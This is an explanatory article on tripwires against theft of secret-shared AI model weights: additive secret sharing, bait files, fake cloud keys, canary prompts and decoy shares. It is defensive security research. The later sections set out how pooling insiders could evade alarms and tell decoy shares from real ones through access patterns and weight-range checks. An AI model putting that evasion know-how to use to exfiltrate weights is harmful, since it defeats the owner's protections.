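# Honeytokens, Decoy Shares and Marked Shares as Tripwires Against the Theft of Secret-Shared Model Weights

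## What is a weight share, and why can copying one go unnoticed?

Honeytokens, decoy shares and marked shares are traps that the owner of an AI model can set for people who steal its weights one piece at a time. A honeytoken is a planted piece of data with no legitimate use, so any use of it is suspicious. A decoy share is a stored file that looks like a piece of the model but plays no part in running it. A marked share is a real piece that the owner has altered slightly and differently for each holder, so that the owner can tell from recovered weights which copy the thieves took. All three are meant to address a weakness in secret sharing, a technique that protects weights very well against one dishonest holder but gives no protection against a full set of them.

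Weights are the numbers that training adjusts inside a neural network, and a large language model has billions of them. Anyone with the complete file and enough hardware can run the model, and the owner cannot take the file back. *CryptoTensors* (2025), a design for a secure weight-file format, lists unauthorised access and illegal redistribution among the threats to weights. Encrypting the stored file gives limited protection, because a machine normally has to decrypt the weights to compute with them, and the people who run that machine can then reach them. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, October 2026) reports researchers' view that an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI showed why AI companies need tighter controls on what staff can reach.

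An owner can guard against theft by never keeping the whole file in one place. Another reason to split it is "shared model governance", described in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), in which several parties control a model and can train or run it only if all of them agree. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) give a commercial reason in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, which concerns models that many participants train together. If any one contributor can take a copy of the full weights, nobody can charge for access and so repay the contributors.

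The simplest way to split a model is to cut it into slices. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, proposed giving each party a separate subset of the parameters, and Long and colleagues give each participant a block of consecutive layers. Because slices consist of real weights, someone who holds most of the slices can try to recover the rest by training. Martic and colleagues found that the difficulty depends less on how many parameters are missing than on their type and location. With secret sharing, someone who holds too few shares to reconstruct the model gets no usable weights. Secret sharing adds more overhead, which Long and colleagues judge prohibitive at scale, although work such as *FuseFSS* (2026) aims to reduce the overhead of two-server computation on language models.

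### One weight, two shares

Suppose one weight is the whole number 37, and all sums wrap around at 256, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. The owner draws a random number between 0 and 255, say 200, and gives it to the first share host (an organisation or machine that stores one share and computes with it). The second host gets 37 − 200 = −163, which becomes 93 after adding 256. Adding the two shares gives 200 + 93 = 293, which wraps around to 293 − 256 = 37, the original weight.

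This is additive secret sharing. *SecureRouter* (2026), a system for running models on hidden data, defines the shares of a secret *x* as two random numbers that add up to *x* modulo *L*. Here *L* is 256. Practical systems apply the same rule to weights encoded as whole numbers in a much larger range.

Now take the position of someone at the second host who sees only the 93. If the weight is 37, the other share must be 200. If the weight is 38, the other share is 201, and if it is 0, the other share is 163. Every one of the 256 possible weights has exactly one partner that fits, and the owner was equally likely to draw any of them. In symbols, for a weight *w*, a random draw *r* and a second share *b*,

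Pr[second share = *b* | *w*] = Pr[*r* = *w* − *b* mod 256] = 1/256,

whatever *w* is. So the 93 is uniformly random and leaves the holder exactly as ignorant as before, however much computing power the holder has. The same goes for the 200. The owner does have to draw a fresh number for every weight. If 200 served for two weights, the second host could subtract one share from the other and read off the difference between the weights.

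For each additional host, the owner draws one more random number. With three hosts, the owner might draw 200 and 150 and subtract both from the weight, 37, to get the last share, which is 199 modulo 256. Someone who holds only two of the three shares still can't learn anything about the weight from them.

The hosts can compute without putting the weight back together. To triple it, each host triples its own share: 200 becomes 600, or 88 modulo 256, and 93 becomes 279, or 23. The results add up to 111, which is 3 × 37. Multiplying two hidden numbers, such as a weight and a piece of a user's input, takes some communication. The standard method, which SecureRouter also uses, relies on a "Beaver triple": shares, prepared in advance, of two random numbers *a* and *b* and of their product *c*. To multiply *x* by *y*, the hosts reveal to each other only the differences ε = *x* − *a* and δ = *y*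 − *b*, and then work out their shares of the answer from

*xy* = *c* + ε*b* + δ*a* + εδ.

With a weight of 37, an input of 5, *a* = 90 and *b* = 17, the hosts reveal 203 and 244 (−53 and −12 modulo 256). The formula then gives 185, which is 37 × 5. Because *a* and *b* are random, nobody can learn anything about the 37 or the 5 from the two revealed numbers.

### Why pooling leaves no record

Suppose an administrator at the first host copies its file of shares. When the hosts then run the multiplication above, they exchange 203 and 244, as they would have without the copy. Each message depends on the shares, the input and the prepared random numbers, and copying a file changes none of these. If an administrator at the second host also copies its file, the two administrators can add the files together number by number to recover the weights. Combining copied shares outside the agreed protocol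 to recover the weights is called pooling.

The security proofs do not rule out hosts copying their shares and combining them. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* (2025), a survey, describes the usual "semi-honest" assumption, under which every party follows the protocol but may try to learn what it can from the data it holds. The guarantee covers a party that examines its own share, but not all the parties combining theirs. The survey also mentions participants who refuse to send data. The others notice a refusal at once because the inference cannot finish, but a host that copies its share gives no such sign, since it keeps returning correct answers.

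Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (2024) write in *Secret Sharing with Snitching* that "security completely collapses" if enough shareholders send each other their shares, and that the dealer (the party who made the shares) cannot tell that this happened without access to an unprotected channel between them. The colluders can also learn whatever they want about the secret without showing each other their shares, by feeding them into a second secure computation of their own. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) write that the other parties on a blockchain can detect and punish active misbehaviour, but that leakage of information is "often impossible to detect".

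Copying a share can still leave traces. A share of a model with 100 billion weights, at eight bytes per number, takes up 800 gigabytes, and moving that much data may show up in a storage log or a network monitor. But those records belong to the host, and whoever copies the share may also be in charge of them.

### The insiders

The threat is a group of colluding insiders, one at each share host, with rights over its storage or machines. They can read the share files and backups while keeping the service running normally, and some can edit logs or switch off monitoring. With additive sharing, they need the shares from every host, and insiders at nine of ten hosts would have only noise. Other schemes set a lower threshold, such as any seven of ten shares. Slicing a model by layers does not remove this threat. Long and colleagues scramble the boundaries between slices at intervals so that slices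 from different times do not fit together, but they assume that no attacker ever holds every slice at once.

The insiders also don't need to know one another. In *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (2021), Goyal, Song and Srinivasan imagined a collector, Trudy, who advertises on the internet for shares of Alice's secret, pays each server well for its share and promises that it won't be caught. Dey, Hajra and colleagues (2026) point out that classical secret sharing has no way to hold the sellers accountable. Later tracing schemes can identify sellers from a device built out of their shares, but only if there are fewer sellers than the threshold. *Traceable Quantum Secret Sharing* (2026) explains that a coalition that reaches the threshold can rebuild and leak the secret itself "without leaving a meaningful tracing target". The insiders considered here hold enough shares to do this.

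Dziembowski and colleagues do address full coalitions. In their scheme, any successful private reconstruction gives at least one colluder a proof that would convict another, so each has to fear betrayal. The scheme is a poor fit for model weights. It fails if a single adversary controls enough of the shares, and an honest host can never produce the proof because it takes no part in an illegal reconstruction. The scheme is also meant for sealed bids, votes and embargoed documents, which become public on a later date, whereas an owner who wants to keep a model private plans no such release.

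### Bait files and canary traps

If the cryptography does not record the theft, the owner can plant something that might. The best-known early example comes from the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, where an intruder broke in during August 1986. *Stalking the Wily Hacker* (Stoll, 1988) describes how the laboratory let him continue while it traced him. The trace reached a city in Germany, but his connections were too brief for telephone technicians to narrow it further. Stoll and his colleagues therefore wrote fictitious memos about computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme. They restricted access to the files' owner and the system manager, and attached alarms. The intruder, who knew how to make himself system manager, found the files and read for more than an hour, which gave the technicians time to finish the trace. A few months later,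 someone in the United States wrote to a secretary whom the laboratory had invented for the memos, asking for more documents.

This intruder disabled accounting and audit trails whenever he could, which matters a good deal for share hosts. The laboratory could still watch him because it recorded his sessions on printers and separate computers attached to the incoming lines, which were invisible even to someone with full privileges on the attacked machine.

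The word "honeytoken" came later, in an email that Augusto Paes de Barros sent to a mailing list on intrusion detection on 21 February 2003. He used it for information that should not be moving across a network at all. Lance Spitzner forwarded the message the same day, in *HoneyTokens* (Spitzner, 2003), to a list on honeypots, which are decoy computers. That July he developed the idea in a paper that Symantec (2003) published. A hospital, for instance, could add a medical record for a nonexistent patient called John F. Kennedy, and any employee who opened it would have to explain why. Spitzner saw insiders as the main target because they have access to files that outsiders never reach, including the bait.

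In a canary trap, each recipient gets a slightly different version of the same material, so that a leaked version can be traced to its recipient. A marked share applies this method to numbers instead of prose. The novelist Tom Clancy coined the term "canary trap" in *Patriot Games* (1987), where the hero writes six versions of each summary paragraph in a secret report and gives every numbered copy a different combination. Four such paragraphs allow 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, more than enough for the novel's 96 copies. The British security service MI5 had long used the method under the name "barium meal test", according to the memoir of its former officer Peter Wright.

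### Touch, use and appearance

These traps can produce evidence at three moments. A touch signal is an alarm that goes off when somebody opens or copies a decoy, like the alarms on Stoll's memos. A use signal comes later, when somebody acts on what they stole. The letter to the imaginary secretary was a use signal, and an attempt to log in with a planted password would be another. An appearance signal comes when stolen material surfaces where the owner can examine it. Map-makers, for example, have drawn roads that do not exist and looked for them in competitors' maps.

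Bowen, Ben Salem and colleagues (2009), in *Monitoring Technologies for Mitigating Insider Threats*, built decoy documents that could trigger an alert when opened, when loaded into memory, when sent out over the network, or when someone tried the fake credentials inside. The first three are touch signals and the last is a use signal, which can reveal a theft even if no monitor detected the copying. Their design did not cover malicious system administrators who control all the defences. They called this case an open problem, but it may be the ordinary one for a share host.

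A decoy detects only what its owner can observe. Spitzner (2003), in *Honeypots*, made the same point about decoy computers, which capture only activity that directly interacts with them. When thieves pool their shares, the owner may be able to observe very little. A touch signal has to come from storage that one of the thieves may administer. The thieves add the shares together on a private machine, so even if they include a decoy by mistake and get garbage, no alarm reaches the owner. A planted password gives a use signal only if they try it on a system that the owner watches, and the owner cannot read the mark in a share as long as the thieves keep the recovered model to themselves.

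## How do decoy files and fake credentials raise an alarm, and how often do they?

A decoy alerts the owner to a theft only if the thief takes or opens it, this produces a signal, and the signal reaches somebody who isn't in on the theft. These chances multiply. If a thief has an 80% chance of picking up the decoy and a 50% chance of then doing something that produces a signal, and the signal has a 90% chance of getting through, the owner hears of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 36% of such thefts. An insider who runs the logging can push the last chance close to zero, so it matters a lot which machine keeps the record. Depending on the type of decoy, that may be the share host's own computer, the owner's web server, a cloud company's log or a name server somewhere on the internet.

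### A decoy file under access auditing

The simplest decoy is an ordinary-looking file, with the operating system set to record every attempt to open it. A program must request a file from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which checks permissions and returns the contents. With auditing switched on, the kernel also logs the time, the user account and the program that made the request. A separate monitor watches the log for the decoy's name and sends an alert when it appears.

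*Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, a 2009 paper by Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues at Columbia University, describes D3, a system that produces decoy documents in bulk and includes a monitor of this kind. The paper also describes an older design in which a user registers a file as bait and the file server alerts the user when anyone opens it.

An owner could also audit the real share, but the log would be little help in detecting theft, because the service reads that file whenever it starts. The service has no use for a decoy share, so even a single read is reason to alert someone.

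The kernel can record only the requests that pass through it. A disk snapshot copies the raw blocks of a whole volume, including the decoys, without opening any files. A thief can attach the snapshot to another computer where auditing is off and read everything there. But backup software opens every file it copies, so a decoy might raise an alarm every night until somebody exempted the backup program. After that, a thief who takes the share from the backup raises no alarm.

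An administrator at the host has easier ways to avoid raising an alarm. Bowen and colleagues expect a sophisticated attacker to kill the monitoring process, and someone with full rights can also edit the log afterwards. The owner can guard against later edits by having the host send each entry immediately to an outside machine, but this does not help if the administrator stops the logging before copying the file. The only clue might then be a gap in the log, which reboots and network faults can also cause.

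### A document that calls home

D3's documents can also send a signal when somebody opens them. The Word version contains a hidden reference to an image on the owner's server. When Word displays the page, it requests the image using a code unique to that document, and the server records the code, the time and the computer's internet address. The PDF version does the same with a few lines of JavaScript, which Adobe's PDF reader can run. The owner keeps the record, so the host's administrator can't edit it, and the signal still works after the file has been taken off-site.

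Whether the signal arrives depends on the thief's software. Bowen and colleagues sent decoy PDF and Word files to a random group of internet users and asked them to open the files. The signal arrived in 11 of 13 tests with PDF files and 10 of 13 with Word files. Four of the five failures involved programs other than Adobe's and Microsoft's (Apple's Preview, Evince, OpenOffice and Google Docs). These users had a working connection and no reason to hide, so the figures measure how often the signal gets through, not how many thieves it would catch. The tests also date from the days of Windows XP and Vista. The file sends no signal if a thief opens it on a computer with no connection or copies it without ever opening it.

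The same documents contain a unique pattern of words in a part of the file that document viewers do not display. A sensor on the host's network can look for this pattern in outgoing traffic, but a thief can hide the pattern by encrypting the file before sending it.

Bowen and colleagues recommend putting several overlapping signals into one decoy, as does *Bait and Snitch*, a later Columbia paper by Voris, Jermyn and colleagues. If the file audit, the network sensor and the document's own signal each miss 30% of thefts, and the misses are independent, all three fail together in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. At a share host the misses are unlikely to be independent, because an administrator who can switch off the audit can often switch off the sensor too. If the administrator always does both, only the document's own signal remains, and the chance of a miss goes back up to 30%.

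### A cloud key with nothing behind it

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, recognises its customers' programs by their access keys. Each key has one part that works like a user name and a secret part that the program uses to sign requests. AWS checks the signature and the key's permissions, then carries out or refuses the request. It can also log the attempt for the customer. To make a honeytoken, the owner opens an empty account, turns on logging, and leaves a key to the account where a thief is likely to look.

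A fake key doesn't need to grant any access. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr describes fake keys whose only permission rule denies everything. AWS still answers a request to identify the key's owner, and the reply persuades the thief that the key is genuine.

Amazon keeps this log where no administrator at a share host can reach it. Someone who switched off the host's auditing, took a disk snapshot, encrypted it and carried it out on a drive would still set off the alarm by trying the key. An owner could leave a different fake key in the configuration files beside each share, supposedly for a storage account holding newer weights. If someone tried one of these keys, the owner would know which host's files the key came from, though not who copied them.

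The alarm stays silent if nobody tries the key. That costs a thief very little if the share was all they came for.

### A decoy model file that runs code

A model file can also serve as a decoy. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* shows how to build one from a pickle file, a common format for saving Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and these can call any function on the computer that loads the file. This is a well-known security hole, since loading a stranger's pickle file lets the stranger run code on your machine. NVIDIA's engineers asked whether defenders could use it too.

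The decoy is a working model with a short piece of code added. When somebody loads the file, the code looks up an internet name that exists only for this decoy. The domain name system (DNS), which turns names into numerical addresses, sends the query to the name server responsible for that name. Here the server belongs to Thinkst, a company that sells such alarms, and Thinkst alerts the decoy's owner. The model then loads and works as usual. In NVIDIA's example, the decoy is named "super_secret_model.pkl" and sits in a storage folder where authorised users are unlikely to touch it.

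Thinkst keeps the record, so the host's administrator can't delete it. But there is no alarm if a thief loads the file on an offline computer or copies it without opening it. A suspicious thief can also check the file for added code before loading it, or extract the numbers with a tool that doesn't run code.

NVIDIA recommends safer formats such as safetensors, and the trick does not work in those. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, dimensions, number type and position of each block of weights. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. The loading program reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and it never treats a byte from the file as an instruction. Unless the loading program has a bug, no choice of weights can make the computer contact anybody.

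The same holds for shares, so a decoy share in a numbers-only format gives no signal when a thief loads it. An owner could store the decoy as a pickle file that runs code when loaded, but it would stand out beside real shares in a numbers-only format. Storing the real shares as pickle files too would expose every honest host to the security hole.

### What the Columbia experiments found

In a small, early study, Bowen and colleagues tested their decoys on real intruders. They set up honeypots on the university network with accounts for three invented users. The accounts held at least 15 directories and 50 to 100 files, including real personal data with the names changed and decoys with titles such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card".

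To find suitable intruders, the researchers first let in attackers who guess common passwords, but these only wanted to add the machines to botnets, networks of hijacked computers. The researchers then posted messages on web forums and chat channels in which an apparent novice gave away the machines' names and passwords. In the first week 20 people logged in, most of them within eight hours of a posting.

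Five of the 20 visitors (25%) set off an alarm. Three tried to log in to Gmail accounts with passwords from a decoy, one changed the password of a fake Gmail account, and one tried a fake university login. With so few visitors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. Some of the visitors were probably just curious and would never have tried a stolen password, so the rate among real thieves may have been higher.

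Almost all the visitors looked at decoys among the first files they viewed, so an intact log of file access would have detected far more of them than the fake passwords did. But deleting the command history was one of the most common things visitors did on arrival, and several wiped whole directories, all from ordinary user accounts. At least two visitors tried to copy decoys to another machine, including a file that contained the university passwords. The researchers saw this because they logged everything that happened on the honeypots. An owner who relied on the fake passwords alone would have learned of a copied file only if the thief then used a password from it. The experiment did not test documents that call home, because the honeypots had no software for opening them.

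The 20 visitors also had little in common with a share host's staff. Bowen and colleagues distinguish masqueraders, who use someone else's account, from traitors, who use their own. A share owner has to worry about traitors, but the visitors were masqueraders who had never seen the machines before. The researchers admitted that they had no good way yet to test the decoys on traitors.

Voris and colleagues report that a later Columbia user study confirmed that decoys can detect masqueraders, and showed that the number of decoys and their location in the file system affect how often people open them. They offer no measurement for insiders, but argue that legitimate users know their own files and have no reason to open a fake one, whereas an intruder has to look around. But an administrator who has run a host's storage for years does not have to look around either.

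### Two million baited prompts

Much larger numbers are available from 2026, but they concern stolen prompts, the text that customers send to AI models. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reported that the security company Dragos had put honeytokens into two million prompts and uncovered breaches at three AI providers. Like a share host, an inference provider (a company that runs models for others) has to compute with its customers' material on machines the customers cannot inspect.

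Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026), each prompt had its own fake secrets, including web links, domain names and AWS keys for empty accounts with full logging. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could trace any attempt to use it to that prompt, the model, the privacy setting and the route the request had taken.

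The routes were hard to trace because many customers reach providers through a router, a service that passes each request on to one of many companies. Dragos included the address of an image on its own server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its internet address. It also sent slightly broken requests. Each company on the route wrapped the next company's error message in its own, so Dragos could unwrap the messages to see the chain. It traced about 2,000 routes, and several hundred included a system it could not identify.

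Fake keys exposed breaches at three hosting providers, where attackers were stealing real customers' data along with the bait. The earliest breach dated back to mid-July. The providers' own monitoring had missed the breaches for as long as four months, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

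The largest breach came in late October. Dragos had sent a couple of hundred AWS keys to one provider during a few short periods, each in a single request. The attackers stole all of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concluded that the attackers were copying traffic as it entered the provider's systems, before it reached the models. The pattern of stolen keys thus let Dragos roughly locate the leak from outside the company.

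Secrets that Dragos had sent to two different providers turned up together on a single rented server almost immediately, which Dragos took as a sign that one attacker had got into both companies. If each share host had its own fake key, and keys from several hosts turned up together in the same way, the share owner would have good reason to fear that somebody had also brought the shares together.

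The attackers did not try to hide their use of the keys. KBY Technologies reports that they tested some keys within hours, listed storage folders, searched for more passwords, tried to switch on AI models at the account's expense, and tried to add users so they could return later. The logs recorded all of their requests to AWS, which numbered in the tens of thousands.

*Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) describes how OpenRouter, a large router, responded. The company dropped three providers, told the customers who might be affected, and withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 endpoints, some as a precaution. An endpoint is a provider's access point for a particular model, and the label is a promise not to keep prompts after processing them. OpenRouter is also adapting the method to run such tests continuously.

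Together AI, one of the providers on OpenRouter's list of incident notices, told customers in *Security event* (2026) about a leak of prompts from June and July. Faisal (2026), in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*, explains that the company had kept samples of prompts for testing in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents mistakenly published a password to that repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts. The decoys still worked after being copied from a request into the test collection and then stolen.

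These results don't give a detection rate. A couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts is about one in ten thousand, but that figure mostly reflects how few of the prompts passed through a provider while it was breached. Nobody knows how many other prompts were read by someone who didn't use the keys. In the late October periods, the attackers seem to have used practically everything they took, but Dragos knows about those periods only because the attackers used what they took.

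Planting many keys helped as well. Suppose a thief has a 2% chance of trying each stolen key, independently of the others. With one key, the owner has a 2% chance of an alarm. With 200 keys, the chance is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. A share owner could therefore plant many keys at each host, but the calculation assumes a careless thief who picks keys at random, and a thief who decides to try none of them will set off no alarm, however many there are.

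### Keys that thieves tried within seconds

Other traps in 2026 measured how quickly thieves act. hrbrmstr helps run a small fleet of honeypots on the open internet, and filled them with configuration files that seemed to contain AWS keys. Over six days in late August and early September, six machines rented from Google Cloud took 52 or 53 sets of keys (the write-up gives both figures).

On 29 August a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets of keys from one honeypot. Ten seconds later it started using them to call Amazon's cheapest text model, and AWS refused all 19 attempts. On 3 September a machine in Brussels took a key and also tried it after ten seconds. The thieves disguised their programs as the web crawlers of well-known AI companies and worked through a list of places where developers keep passwords for AI services. hrbrmstr could not tell whether one person ran all six machines or several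 people were sharing the same tools.

A separate group made 34 calls in one second with stolen keys, using different machines from the ones that had stolen them. An owner who checked only the address that set off the alarm would have missed the machine that stole the key, but could still tell from the key which decoy it came from.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) found much the same in a five-day test in May. CyberDesserts left fake AWS keys on what looked like exposed AI servers, and six sets of attackers, each with its own tools, sought them. The attackers tried most of the keys in under 90 seconds.

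At this speed, an alarm can arrive while the thief is still at work, and a company could cut off the thief's access before much else happens. A share owner would also need the alarm to come early. If the thieves need all ten shares, an alarm at the second host still leaves time to replace every share with a fresh one. An alarm after the tenth comes too late to prevent the theft, though it lets the owner find out what happened.

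### Alarms without a thief

A honeytoken should have no legitimate use, but software may still handle it. KBY Technologies reports that, in the Dragos study, a Chinese AI lab fetched the planted links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models between July and October, including about two-thirds of the requests marked as off limits for storage or data collection. Dragos did not name the lab in its write-up. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Dragos identified the AI company MiniMax as having exposed users' confidential data.

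According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in a log, and opened some of them automatically. It has since switched this off on the routes where it confirmed the problem. If this explanation is right, a security tool set off many of these alarms while working more or less as intended, and anyone who counted each opened link as a theft would have been badly wrong. The alarms were still useful because they revealed that the company was keeping links from prompts that customers had asked it not to store.

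People, rather than an automatic scanner, appear to have set off one alarm. KBY Technologies describes a link that somebody posted in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Within two minutes, people in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it on three desktop computers and three phones. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy of the whole thing. These people may have been employees looking into Dragos's complaint, but the alarm can't establish their reasons.

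Links are especially easy to set off by accident, because much ordinary software opens them to check for viruses or show a preview. A fake key is harder to set off by accident, since using one takes a signed request to AWS. But some security tools test any key they find to see whether it is live, so a conscientious security team at a share host could trip the alarm by running such a tool.

The monitoring system can also raise alarms of its own. Bowen and colleagues used a program that logged in to each of their fake Gmail accounts and read the list of recent visits. The program took a failed login to mean that a thief had changed the password, unless there was another explanation, such as a network fault. Voris and colleagues add that false alarms may rise for a while after a company places new decoys on its employees' computers, until people learn which files are fake.

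Even a low rate of accidental triggers adds up across many decoys. An owner with 20 decoys at each of ten hosts has 200 in all. If each has a 1% chance per year of an accidental trigger, the owner can expect two false alarms a year, while a real theft of all the shares might never happen. One remedy is to leave the decoys in place for some weeks before relying on them, and see which programs touch them. The owner can then exempt those programs, but as with backups, each exemption gives a thief a way to avoid the alarm.

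### What these thieves had in common

All the thieves who set off a fake key in 2026 did so by trying it online, often within hours and sometimes within seconds. An AWS key is useless away from Amazon's computers, and the only sure way to find out what it opens is to use it. Thieves also have reason to hurry, because the owner can cancel a key at any moment. The thieves in hrbrmstr's honeypots may have been checking the keys for resale or looking for free use of AI models, and both would require a call to AWS.

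Stolen weights differ on each of these points. They work on the thief's own hardware, the owner cannot cancel them, and a thief can check them without contacting anyone. People who have pooled their shares can load the result on a private machine, even a year later, and type in a question. If the answer is sensible, they know the shares were real.

The field results also come from a biased sample. Fake credentials detect only the thieves who use them, so every thief counted in such a study will always have used what they stole. Somebody who copied the same prompts, read them for business secrets and ignored the keys would not appear in Dragos's figures. hrbrmstr's honeypots are a partial exception because they serve the keys themselves and so record a theft even if the thief does nothing further, but they still attract mainly people looking for keys.

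A fake key beside each share would therefore work best against outsiders who break into several hosts and take whatever they find. The attackers in the Dragos study behaved this way, copying whole streams of requests and trying the secrets in them. The key would work less well against an insider at a share host, because an administrator who has agreed to sell one file for a fixed price has no reason to try the key next to it.

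## Can a fake share pass for a real one?

A fake key works only on thieves who use it, and a thief who wants only the share may never do so. A decoy share is bait for that thief. If they cannot tell the decoy from the real file, they may open or copy it, which gives a touch signal, or take it instead of the real one.

Nobody appears to have published a scheme that plants decoy shares to catch people who pool their shares. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing*, by Gong, Kate and colleagues, also tries to prevent private pooling, but it uses incentives instead of traps. Still, what decoy shares could do follows fairly directly from the definition of secret sharing.

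### One file on its own

Take the second host from the earlier example, which holds 93 as its share of the weight 37. The owner draws another random number between 0 and 255, say 41, and stores it beside the 93. Both numbers are uniformly random, whatever the weight is. For any test that a thief might run on the number alone,

Pr[test passes | real share] = Pr[test passes | decoy].

The same is true of a file of 100 billion numbers, as long as the owner draws each number independently. Someone who finds 19 decoys and one real share, and can judge them only by their contents, has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one.

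Decoys can be just as convincing in schemes with a lower threshold. The textbook chapter *Secret Sharing* gives the example of a master key for the internet's name system, which any five of seven people can rebuild. *How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) shows that in Adi Shamir's scheme, the standard one of this kind, any set of shares below the threshold has the same distribution as random numbers. A thief with four files from a five-of-seven Shamir scheme could not tell from their contents whether any were fake.

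Matching a real share's size, name and dates takes more work than faking its contents. A decoy has to be as large as a real share, and random numbers don't compress, so 19 decoys of an 800-gigabyte share would need 15.2 terabytes at each host. The decoys' names have to follow the same pattern as the real ones, and if the owner replaces the real shares every month, the decoys need new contents and new dates on the same day.

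Read traffic is harder to fake, because the service reads only the real share and many file systems record when each file was last read. The owner could make the service read the decoys too, but then a read of a decoy would no longer be suspicious. An administrator who knows which file the service loads can identify the real share without any of these clues.

### Adding two files together

The thieves learn much more once they compare files from different hosts. They learn nothing in the toy example, because adding the decoy 41 to the first host's 200 gives 241, which is a valid weight. But practical systems leave far more room between the size of the weights and the point where the sums wrap around.

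Suppose each share is a 64-bit number, so that sums wrap around at 2⁶⁴, and the owner stores each weight as a whole number smaller than 2²⁰ (about a million) in size, positive or negative. A weight of 0.37, for instance, might become 24,248 after multiplication by 65,536 and rounding. Two matching shares always add up to a number in this range. If one of them is a decoy, the sum is equally likely to be any of the 2⁶⁴ possible values, and only about 2²¹ of those are plausible weights. The chance that a mismatched pair looks right at one position is therefore

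2²¹ / 2⁶⁴ = 2⁻⁴³,

or about one in 8.8 trillion.

So the thieves need only eight bytes from the same position in each file. With 1,000 files at each of two hosts, there are a million possible pairs, and the chance that any wrong pair passes is about one in 8.8 million. They can lower that chance further by checking another position.

More hosts do not help the owner much. If each of ten hosts has one real share and 20 decoys, there are 21¹⁰, or about 17 trillion, ways to choose one file from each host. About two wrong combinations would pass at a single position, and checking a second position would almost certainly rule them out. The thieves don't have to try every combination. In seconds, a laptop can work out the 4.1 million possible totals for five of the hosts, do the same for the other five, sort both lists and look for pairs of totals, one from each list, that nearly cancel.

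This calculation does not alert the owner. The thieves must first read eight bytes from every decoy, though, and an intact access log would record those reads unless they worked from a disk snapshot. They can also compare the shares before moving anything large, so a thousand decoys would not force them to copy a thousand files. A few kilobytes from each host would be enough to find the pair worth copying.

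Tompa and Woll point out that if the legal secrets fill the whole range, nobody can detect a false share from the result. The owner can't make every sum a legal weight, though, because the hosts need the spare room for their calculations. Multiplying two 20-bit numbers gives a 40-bit number, and adding up 8,000 such products, as a layer of a large network might, takes about 53 bits.

Even without spare room, the thieves could test a pair of shares by looking at more positions. Trained weights usually cluster around zero, while the sums from a mismatched pair spread evenly across the range. If 95% of the real weights lie in the middle quarter of the range, a real pair would give about 47 or 48 such values in 50 positions, and a mismatched pair about 12 or 13. The chance of a mismatched pair giving even 40 is less than one in a trillion.

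### Honey encryption

Thieves who guess passwords can run the same sort of check. *Honey Encryption* (Juels and Ristenpart, 2014) considers a 16-digit card number encrypted with a password. An attacker with the encrypted file can try every likely password offline. A wrong one gives 16 random bytes, and the chance that all of them are digits is (10/256)¹⁶, or less than 2⁻⁷⁴, so the attacker can discard every result that isn't a card number.

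Their solution makes every wrong password produce a believable card number. Before encryption, an encoder turns the message into a random-looking number, called the seed, with more seeds reserved for common messages than for rare ones. For example, 10.7% of the PINs in one large collection were 1234, so the encoder assigns 10.7% of all seeds to 1234 and picks one of them at random to encode it. The software then encrypts the seed. Decrypting with a wrong password gives some other seed, which the decoder turns into a PIN that somebody might well have chosen. If the most popular password has a 1% chance of being the right one, even an attacker with unlimited computing power can recover an encrypted card number only about 1% of the time.

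An owner could try this with weights by sharing each weight's seed between the hosts. A mismatched pair would then give a random seed, which decodes to a plausible weight, so the check on size would not reveal the mismatch. But the hosts could no longer compute directly on their shares. They can triple an ordinary shared weight by tripling both shares, but doing this to a shared seed gives a seed that decodes to an unrelated weight. The hosts would have to decode every weight jointly under secret sharing before using it. If they stored the results to save time, thieves could copy those instead.

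A file of weights that each look plausible on their own would behave like an untrained network and answer any question with gibberish. To fool somebody who loads the file, the encoder would have to turn almost every random seed into a working model.

Juels and Ristenpart faced a smaller version of this problem with RSA keys, which consist of two large prime numbers. If the encoder treats the primes as ordinary numbers, a wrong password nearly always gives numbers that aren't prime, which a quick test reveals. Their first solution was to hide the two primes in a list of more than 35,000 random numbers and have the decoder take the first two primes it finds. This increased the encrypted key to about 4.5 megabytes, although they also describe more compact encoders. There is no comparable test for whether a list of 100 billion numbers is a good language model, apart from running it.

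The survey *Cyber Deception for Computer and Network Security* (2020) calls the encoder the main challenge in extending honey encryption, because it is hard to build for complicated structured data. The GenoGuard system has an encoder for genomes, but *How Much Does GenoGuard Really "Guard"?* (2019) describes attacks on it. Geneticists have statistics on which variants occur together, but the only known way to find a good combination of weights is to train a model.

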